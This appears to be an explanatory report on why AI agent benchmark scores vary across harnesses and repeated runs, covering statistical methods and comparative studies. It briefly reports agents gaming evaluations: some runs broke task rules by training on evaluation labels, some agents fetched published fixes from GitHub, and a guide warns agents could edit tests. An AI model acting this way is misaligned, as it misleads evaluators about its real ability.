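# Reproducing AI agent evaluations with a different harness

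## What is an agent harness, and what counts as reproducing a result?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. The software, called the harness, gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results to it and ends the run. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, such as repairing a program, booking a flight or finishing a game, with a rule for scoring them. People usually cite the score under the model's name alone, although no model could have earned it without a harness.

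Agent evaluation results can be hard to reproduce because AI laboratories often report scores from harnesses whose code and prompts they have not released. When outsiders run the same model in a public harness and get a different score, the laboratory may have overstated its result, the public harness may be worse, or one side may have had a lucky run. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know what a harness does at each step and what counts as getting the same result.

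### One step of a run

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its kit for building agents, gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive: standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. The request is a small part of the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inserts before the request: which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask for permission, any instructions from the user's configuration files, the current folder and the type of command shell.

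The model then answers, either in plain text or with a request for a tool. In the example it requests `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. Before anything runs, the harness must parse the answer, that is, turn it into an action, and harnesses can differ in how they do this. Suppose the request contains a stray comma. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that a strict parser will record a failed tool call where a permissive one recovers the request and carries on, so identical output from the model can end in failure under one harness and success under the other. A harness can also let the model try again. In mini-swe-agent, a small public harness for coding tasks, a badly formatted answer produces an error message, which the harness adds to the conversation before the loop continues,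 according to Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*. The failed attempt uses up a step.

Some harnesses also check for permission before they act. The open-source harness OpenHands can pause until the user approves the action. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives a rejection message if a request is refused, and it typically tries something else. If the action is allowed, the harness runs the command and collects the output, which shows that three tests failed.

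That output has to enter the context of the next step, or the model won't see it. In the simplest arrangement, every step appends its messages to a completely linear history, as described on mini-swe-agent's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. This works well for three failing tests, but after some hundreds of steps the history may outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. Many harnesses then replace the older history with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. The harness can also keep or drop the model's private reasoning from earlier steps. Codex keeps it and sends it back in encrypted form with the next request.

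The last part of the harness is the rule for continuing. Anthropic's kit keeps looping as long as the model requests tools, and stops when the model replies in text only. In the example, the model reads two files on its second turn and edits auth.ts and re-runs the tests on its third. The tests pass, and the model closes with a short message. But the developer may also cap the number of turns that use tools. With a cap of two, the same run would stop just before the edit, the tests would still fail, and a benchmark would record a failure even though the model would have fixed the code on its next turn.

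### The five parts of a setup

When the loop ends, a person or program, called a grader, still has to judge the work. Anthropic's kit labels a run "success" if the model finished without hitting a limit or an error, but the code may still be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For auth.ts, a sensible grader would run a clean copy of the tests, since an agent that can edit files could have edited the tests too.

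Five things, then, went into the score.

| Part | What it covers | In the auth.ts run |
|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | The trained language model, in a particular version | The Claude model that answers |
| Harness (H) | The software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules | System prompt, tools for reading and editing files, compaction |
| Environment (E) | What the agent acts on | The project's code, its tests and the computer they run on |
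| Budget (B) | The tokens (units of text), time, money, actions and attempts open to the agent | A cap of two turns, or no cap |
| Grader (G) | The program, person or model that turns a finished run into a score | A clean copy of the tests |

Together they make up the setup, and the score S is a function of all five:

S = f(M, H, E, B, G)

Nobody knows the form of f, but the notation helps track why two scores differ, since the cause may lie in any argument that differs between them. Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem, because a table that lists only M and S doesn't show which argument caused the difference. S can also vary between runs. Model output is partly random, so the same five inputs can produce a pass today and a failure tomorrow, and a published score is one draw or an average of several. There is also no reason to expect the effects of the arguments to be additive.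 A prompt that suits one model may hinder another, in which case there is no constant "harness bonus" to subtract from every score.

Some settings are hard to assign to one part. The stopping rule belongs to the harness, but the limit it enforces belongs to the budget. The "effort" setting in Anthropic's kit, which runs from low to max and changes how many tokens the model spends per turn, could go under the model or the budget; reporting it with the score matters more than where it is classified. Prompts are harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues treat the wording that defines a task as part of the benchmark and everything added to it as part of the harness. They compare the prompt in BFCL, a benchmark for tool use, with the one in smolagents, a general-purpose public harness. BFCL's prompt is roughly 200 words and fixes only an output format, while smolagents' is roughly 2,000 words and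 adds worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. Even the same model can behave differently across providers, since a prompt that runs through one provider's interface may trigger a content filter at another's.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which gives the agent tasks, records its steps and totals the grades. In this report, "harness" on its own means the agent harness. "Scaffold", which is common in titles and older papers, means the same thing.

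### Three ways to reproduce a result

Economists have a vocabulary for repeating results that applies quite well to agent evaluations. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) reserves "replicability" for tests on new data and "reproducibility" for tests on the same data, and divides reproducibility into three types. For agents, the benchmark's tasks take the place of the data.

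Dreber and Johannesson call re-running the original code on the original data "computational reproducibility". In an agent evaluation, this means using the laboratory's own harness with the same model version, tasks, budget and grader. They recount that in 1986 Dewald, Thursby and Anderson sought the data and code for 54 macroeconomics papers, obtained both for nine, and reproduced the results of two of those nine. Agents' results also vary between runs, so even a perfect re-run may not match the published figure.

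In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued early on that agent research had this kind of reproducibility problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and WebArena, a set of tasks on cloned websites, they found that many reported accuracies were higher than the best of their own five reruns. Many of the problems they found were unrelated to the model. The developers of two agents, LATS and STeP, had counted some incorrectly completed tasks as correct and had left out one and eight tasks respectively. WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post, so tasks that involved posting were much more likely to fail when run one after another. The code was public, which made these faults possible to find but did not prevent them. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, and the next sections cover more recent evidence.

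An outsider who doesn't have the original harness can write a new one from what the laboratory published. Dreber and Johannesson call this recreate reproducibility. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues measured how well it works in social science in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They gave AI agents the original data and a methods description extracted from each of 48 papers, hid the code and results, and had the agents write the analysis from scratch. The three best agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time.

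That record is fairly good, but it probably overstates how well the method would work for harnesses. Human checkers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, and a regression has a standard form, unlike a one-paragraph description of an agent's memory. Even so, the largest source of error was incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. Kohler and colleagues could establish this only because they had the original code. For each wrong number, an AI agent compared the relevant passages in the original and new programs and identified the discrepancy.

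Economists test whether a finding holds under other reasonable choices of analysis, which Dreber and Johannesson call **robustness reproducibility**. For an agent, one might change the wording of the system prompt, the compaction rule, or the whole harness. Because the setup is deliberately different from the original, a different score does not by itself mean that anyone made a mistake.

If a laboratory does not publish its harness, only people it gives access to can re-run the evaluation. Others can try to rebuild the harness, but they cannot confirm that they succeeded. If their scores differ from the laboratory's, they have no original code to check for the cause, and even matching scores may come from two quite different harnesses. If the tasks are also secret, outsiders have neither the code nor the data, which Dreber and Johannesson regard as the hardest case. Anyone with access to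 the model and a set of tasks can still run a robustness test. Most outside runs with a public harness are in effect robustness tests, including some reported as failed reproductions.

### Three claims and the tests they need

How much a robustness test can settle depends on the original claim, and reports of agent results tend to run three different claims together.

"This setup scored x" is a claim about a past event. Others can check it by re-running the original code or, if they can't, by inspecting the records. A full transcript contains every output and tool call of a run, so if the laboratory releases the transcripts and the final state of the environment, outsiders can regrade the runs without the harness. A lower score from a different harness does not contradict the claim, because f(M, H₁, E, B, G) and f(M, H₂, E, B, G) are different quantities.

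"This model can do the task under these conditions" means that there is at least one harness that respects the conditions and with which the model succeeds. One example is the claim that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, finished the game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. One success is enough to establish such a claim, whoever wrote the harness, provided that the harness kept to the conditions and the grader was right. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a poor harness or a poor task can make a capable model fail. Anthropic's guide notes that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken, and gives the example of a grader that looked for a script at a file path the instructions had never mentioned. A single failed run is therefore almost no evidence against the claim, but repeated failure across several good harnesses, on a task that somebody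 has shown to be solvable, would be serious evidence.

Saying that a model "can" do something also doesn't specify how often it succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent trials, its chance of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its chance of succeeding in all three is 0.75³, or about 42%. The guide calls the chance of at least one success in k trials pass@k, and the chance of success in all k trials pass^k. A claim that a model can do something should therefore include the number of attempts it took as one of the conditions.

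Showing that one model is better than another requires a test that compares f(M₁, H, E, B, G) with f(M₂, H, E, B, G), so that only M changes, and finds a gap larger than the ordinary variation between runs. If each laboratory used its own harness, the results are a comparison of two products, which is still useful to a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues separate the buyer's question from the researcher's because buyers need to know what an agent costs to run, while researchers want to know which change to a model made it more accurate. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction and ask for a fixed harness only where the aim is to compare models.

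A comparison between two models can mislead even when both run in the same harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of advice from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra, describes an evaluation in which a newer model appeared to improve on its predecessor. The newer model habitually added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns, and so happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and anyone who tested both models only in that harness would have missed the problem. Repeating the comparison in a second harness without the defect would have had a good chance of exposing it.

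## How much do repeated runs of the same setup differ?

A score gap between two harnesses is evidence that the harness affects scores only if it is larger than the gap expected between two runs of the same setup. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves a simulated customer and the grader checks the final state of a database. The agent solved 11 tasks (0.733). When they repeated the run with the same model, harness, tasks and settings, it solved 13 (0.867).

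Thirteen of the 15 tasks had the same result in both runs, and the other two went from failure to success. With only 15 tasks, each is worth 6.7 points, so those two changes raised the score by 13 points. The largest gap Zhang and colleagues saw when they changed the harness was 27 points, or four tasks. Because the repeated runs differed, they present their harness comparison as an estimate and make no claim of significance.

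### Chance in the tasks and chance in the runs

A benchmark score depends on chance both because runs vary and because another equally good set of tasks might have been easier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variances from these two sources add up. In one example, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, and two thirds of the variance of a single-run score comes from the agent's inconsistency on given tasks. Running every task twice cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

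An outsider who repeats a laboratory's evaluation uses the laboratory's own tasks, so if the setup is the same, only variation between runs can explain a gap in scores. The choice of tasks also matters when someone claims that one model or harness is better at coding in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the second is not reliably better, because a new set of 100 questions would move such a score by about 5 in either direction. Wang therefore criticises benchmarks whose error bars reflect only the differences between reruns, which is a fair objection when the claim is a general one.

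That variation has a simple formula. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator runs every task R times. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the average score is

Var(S) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the sum, while a task it solves half the time adds the most, 0.25. If the agent solves 30 of 100 tasks half the time and the rest always or never, the sum is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. Dividing by 100² gives a variance of 0.00075, so one run has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The difference between two runs has twice that variance and falls within ±7.6 points 95% of the time. One run could therefore score 52% and the next 59% without giving any reason to look for a cause. Averaging five runs on each side would shrink the range to ±3.4 points.

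Evaluators don't know the pᵢ in advance, so they have to estimate them from repeated runs. Many take the standard deviation of a few total scores, which discards most of the information. Wang simulated five runs on 100 coin-flip questions and found that a variance estimate from the five totals was about 500 times more variable than one from the question-level results. Even two runs give a rough estimate. They disagree on task i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the number of disagreements estimates the sum in the formula. In the τ-bench case, two disagreements on 15 tasks imply a standard deviation of about 6.7 points for one run and a 95% range of roughly ±18 points for the difference between two. Two disagreements are too few for a precise estimate, but the 13-point jump falls within that range.

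### Why identical runs diverge

A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that runs differed even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. The software that serves a model rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, and these small differences can change which token the model picks.

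One changed token affects everything after it, because the model conditions on its own earlier output. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens matched. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

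Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness, and the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 percentage point. Miller also advises against it on statistical grounds, because it can turn variation between runs, which repeated runs would average out, into variation between tasks that remains after averaging.

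A run's result can depend on whether the agent recovers from one early mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on a data-extraction task, with newly generated data each time. In every run, the agent first requested page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it tried page 1 after three or four rejections and solved the task. In the other 16 it kept repeating the rejected request and then submitted an empty file.

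Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists errors in an agent's plugins alongside random sampling. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a company hosting a model can change the build, load or routing behind it at any time, so two runs under the same model name may not have used quite the same system. In τ-bench, the customer is a language model whose replies can vary, and the computer that hosts the environment may also matter. When an outage or unannounced update affects many tasks at once, their outcomes are no longer independent, and the formula will usually understate the true variation.

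### How large the variation is in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software issues whose fixes are graded by automated tests. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

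The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks if the agent has an even chance of solving about 225 of them, a larger share of borderline tasks than the worked example assumed. The results for repeated attempts are consistent with many tasks being borderline. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

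These figures may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. The three models in the study are much weaker, and an agent that solves nearly every task has few borderline tasks on which its results could vary. On the other hand, neither harness used compaction, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more.

In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one mid-range model passed 15 of the 32 test cases in all five identical runs, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The headline score, a 0–100 index that also includes other measures of quality, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. A fairly stable overall score can therefore hide a lot of variation in the results for individual cases.

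Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each on one task, in which an agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the resulting program by AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

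These figures exclude the ten runs, out of 312, that broke the task's rules, for example by training on the labelled data meant for evaluation. Including them raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs, so anyone who reports the best of many runs should first check that it followed the rules.

The data needed to calculate figures like these don't exist for most public leaderboards. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and found few repeated runs of the same model and harness on the same task, so they could not separate run-to-run variation from other variation.

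### Comparing two harnesses task by task

Suppose someone runs a model once in each of two harnesses, A and B, on the same 80 tasks, and both score close to 50%. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about ±15.5 points for their difference. Much of that width is unnecessary, because an easy set of tasks would have raised both scores. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each task: +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these differences is the gap between the harnesses. When the gap is small, its standard error is about √(q/n), where q is the share of tasks on which the harnesses disagree and n is the number of tasks.

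If harnesses A and B disagree on 15% of the 80 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.15/80), or 4.3 points, and the 95% interval is about ±8.5 points. If A alone solves seven of those twelve tasks and B alone solves the other five, A leads by 2.5 points, with an interval from roughly −6 to +11. This much disagreement isn't a sign that the harnesses have different strengths, because two runs of the single setup in the 100-task example would also disagree on 15% of tasks on average.

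To find out how many tasks a study needs, one has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if that gap is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × q/δ²

With q = 0.15 and a true gap of 3 points, this gives about 1,300 tasks. Miller's example, which uses somewhat different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and some have fewer than 100.

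Repeating the runs can make up for part of the shortfall. If the disagreements in the 80-task example were all luck, about 17 runs per harness would give roughly the same precision as running 1,300 tasks once. But if A is better at some tasks and B at others, repeats will not remove the uncertainty about which kind of task a new set would contain. Wang found that luck was usually the larger source of disagreement between pairs of models. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the smallest significant gap was 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeats. These results are only a rough guide, because two harnesses around the same model may behave differently from two models.

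For a claim about a fixed benchmark, evaluators can work out how many runs they need directly from the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. A single run of each agent may be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

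### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

The 2.5-point lead in the 80-task example is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two harnesses perform equally well, because the interval still includes an 11-point lead for A. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, and in a small study they are also compatible with large differences. In the τ-bench experiment, GPT-4o scored 27 points higher in one harness than in another, but with 15 tasks the difference was not significant (p = 0.289).

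Showing that two harnesses are equivalent requires a test that reverses the usual burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 5 points. The starting assumption is that the true gap is at least 5 points in either direction, and the data have to rule this out. In the usual version of the test, the harnesses count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5.

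The 80-task study was too small to show that the harnesses score within 5 points of each other. Its 90% interval is about ±7.1 points, so even a tie would not rule out a larger gap. At the same rate of disagreement, a study would need about 510 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing agreement within 5 points if the harnesses really were equal. For agreement within 3 points, it would need about 1,400.

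The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone with an interval of ±7 points could decide that 8 points is negligible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest planning a comparison around the smallest difference that would change a decision, and the margin can be set the same way. Showing equivalence within 5 points would not help much in checking a laboratory's claim of a 4-point lead over a rival. A statistically significant gap can also lie within the margin. With enough data, an evaluator might find that A leads by 1 point, give or take half a point, which is a real difference but may be too small to matter.

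Even a narrow interval around zero can mislead if the score could not have shown a difference. Zhang and colleagues tested whether faults that grow more frequent hurt agents more than a constant rate of faults with the same average. The estimated difference was zero for all three models, with an interval of less than one point either way. However, a model could have affected its score only by skipping a page after a fault, and no model did so in 120 runs. Zhang and colleagues did not treat the result as good evidence of no effect.

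A study can guard against this by including a change that is expected to affect the results. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched to a larger model, the average score rose by about seven standard errors, so their design could detect a real effect even though it could not reliably rank the harnesses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that uses paired comparisons, preset equivalence margins and two checks. One check compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, and the other makes a comparison where a difference is known to exist. For harnesses, one could compare the public harness with itself, then with a copy that lacks an important tool. The first pair should pass the equivalence test and the second should fail it.

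## How much does changing only the harness move a score?

Estimates of how much changing the harness moves a score, with the same model and tasks, range from no detectable difference to more than 70 points. Anyone trying to repeat a laboratory's result in a public harness also needs to know whether the difference is about the same for every model.

### Harness effects and interactions

The simplest assumption is that a harness adds or subtracts the same number of points whichever model runs in it. A score would then be the overall average plus a model effect and a harness effect. Whatever those leave unexplained is the interaction, the points that a particular model gains or loses in a particular harness:

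S = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, adds a term for variation between repeated runs. If a study has only one run per pairing of model and harness, the interaction term includes that variation.

Suppose models A and B both run in harnesses X and Y, with these scores:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
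|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| Average | 55 | 53 | 54 |

Model A's average is 1 point above the overall average of 54, and so is harness X's. With no interaction, A would score 54 + 1 + 1 = 56 in X. It actually scores 60, so the interaction is +4. The same calculation gives +4 for B in Y and −4 for the other two pairings. A leads B by 10 points in X and trails it by 6 in Y. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking of the models reverses whenever the interaction (here 4) is larger than the model effect (here 1).

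Because of interactions between model and harness, a public harness may rank models differently from a laboratory's unpublished one. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure that they can check a claim that one model is better than another without access to the original harness. If interactions were always zero, the unpublished harness might still raise the laboratory's scores, but both harnesses would put the models in the same order.

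Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found large ones. They ran four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses and repeated every task four times. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, the average percentage solved was:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
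| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek leads MiniMax by 5.6 points in Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, but trails it by 30.6 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The ranking reverses because the interaction across these four scores (9.0 points) is larger than the model effect (6.3 points). With 45 tasks, the 5.6-point lead could be luck, so the reversal is uncertain. The interaction is much less likely to be luck, because MiniMax scores 32 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek scores 4 points lower.

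The interaction figures in *When Agents Fail* instead measure how often a run ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can use. For Kimi in Codex CLI, this rate was 17.6 points lower on the SWE-bench tasks than adding the separate effects of the model and harness would predict. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it was 14.4 points higher than predicted. A model and harness that work badly together on one benchmark may therefore work well together on another.

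### Studies that found large differences

Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of model developers, found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% (presumably percentage points). It gives no confidence intervals, but 11 points is much larger than the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. These are the widest gaps Epoch AI saw, so two typical harnesses would differ by less.

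*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) compared harnesses built for a single benchmark with a generalist harness that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If each harness were equally likely to score higher, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time and at least 11 about 0.3% of the time. The SWE-bench result is therefore stronger, although these percentages assume that the comparisons were independent, and some used the same model at two levels of reasoning effort.

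In HAL, which harness worked better also depended on the model family. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Anyone who tested both families only in SeeAct would have underrated the Claude models. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of the harness on cost by comparing two runs with nearly the same accuracy, GPT-5 in SeeAct for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use for $1,577. These runs differ in both model and harness, so the harness alone may not explain the difference in cost.

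In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to compare harnesses. Its latest version has 300 workplace tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and carrying the changes into a report. They ran ten models in seven harnesses, once per task, on the 274 tasks that did not involve images or other media. For nine of the models, the average scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, another open-source agent. Some models' rankings also changed with the harness. GLM-5.3 scored 8.7 points above Kimi K3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 3.4 points below it in a small harness called Nanobot.

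In the latest version of Harness-Bench, the seven harnesses' averages over all models and tasks run from 59.7 to 66.3, a range of 6.6 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) still cites the range from an earlier version, which was 23.8 points across six harnesses and 106 tasks. That older figure is a poor guide to the current benchmark, but the drop doesn't show that harnesses have become more alike, because the tasks and the number of harnesses changed between versions.

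Yao and colleagues looked through the records of Qwen's runs to find out why it scored so poorly in Goose. In 261 runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, almost always to read a file. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, and Qwen made no calls to missing tools there. Other models in Goose read files through the command line. But Qwen's calls to missing tools occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the 39-point gap by themselves. In two other tasks, Qwen worked out the key decisions and then kept reconsidering the details without writing a plan.

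*When Agents Fail* reports the largest gaps. On the 75 tasks of LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 averaged 12.7% in Pi CLI and 87.0% in Codex CLI. All four models did best there in Codex CLI, 15 to 63 points ahead of the next-best harness. The size of this advantage varied a great deal between models, but most of it is a harness effect in the additive model's sense.

On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, and 70 in OpenCode. Nearly all the low-scoring runs had ended normally. Zhang and colleagues found that in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs, the model said in its reasoning that it would take an action and then never took it. They found no such cases in the other two harnesses. Within Pi CLI and Codex CLI, however, the runs with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below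 the runs without it, so whatever held Kimi back also affected runs without the fault.

### Studies that found small differences

Liu and Han ran the most closely controlled of these comparisons. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and re-ran every model in at least one harness without changing anything. All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had judged would take more than an hour, and four of the models also attempted most of the remaining tasks. In early trials with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of cases. Liu and Han discarded those trials and blocked the agents' internet access.

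The larger set (445 tasks for most models) gives twelve comparisons, one for each of four models on each of three pairs of harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the score difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero, which meets the standard for equivalence at that margin. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although their designs are very different. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model only a command line.

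Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share that changed was 13% after an unchanged rerun, 13% after a change of harness, and 26% after a change of model. A harness that reliably solved one or two extra tasks would be hard to detect this way, because about six tasks change on a rerun anyway. But the comparison does rule out each harness having a large set of tasks that only it can solve. Agents also ended up editing much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

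One of their results shows how easily a single run could mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

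There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This may be because the model sometimes exceeded the length limit on a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the tasks where this had happened, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076), which supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

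*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model does better in its own developer's harness. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's with the same models in deepagents, a harness that works with many developers' models. On 80 private tasks, each run twice, Opus scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equivalent.

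The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points (−17.2 to −0.8) on 61 tasks taken from working codebases and led by 23.7 points (+2.6 to +44.7) on 19 programming contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two nearly cancel. When a permutation test reassigned the labels "codebase" and "contest" at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. But the finding needs a new test before anyone relies on it, because Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, as it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

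The 80 tasks were not a random sample either. Arjmandi first ran Claude and GPT-5.5 in their own developers' harnesses on 256 tasks, then kept all 24 on which they disagreed and 56 on which they agreed. This raised the share of disagreements from 9% to 30%. Many of the 24 are probably borderline, so the differences on the selected set may not match those on the full set.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The largest difference was with MiniMax M2.5, which scored 8 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose (95% interval: 0 to 18 points). With only one run per task, these results can't distinguish an 8-point harness effect from no effect.

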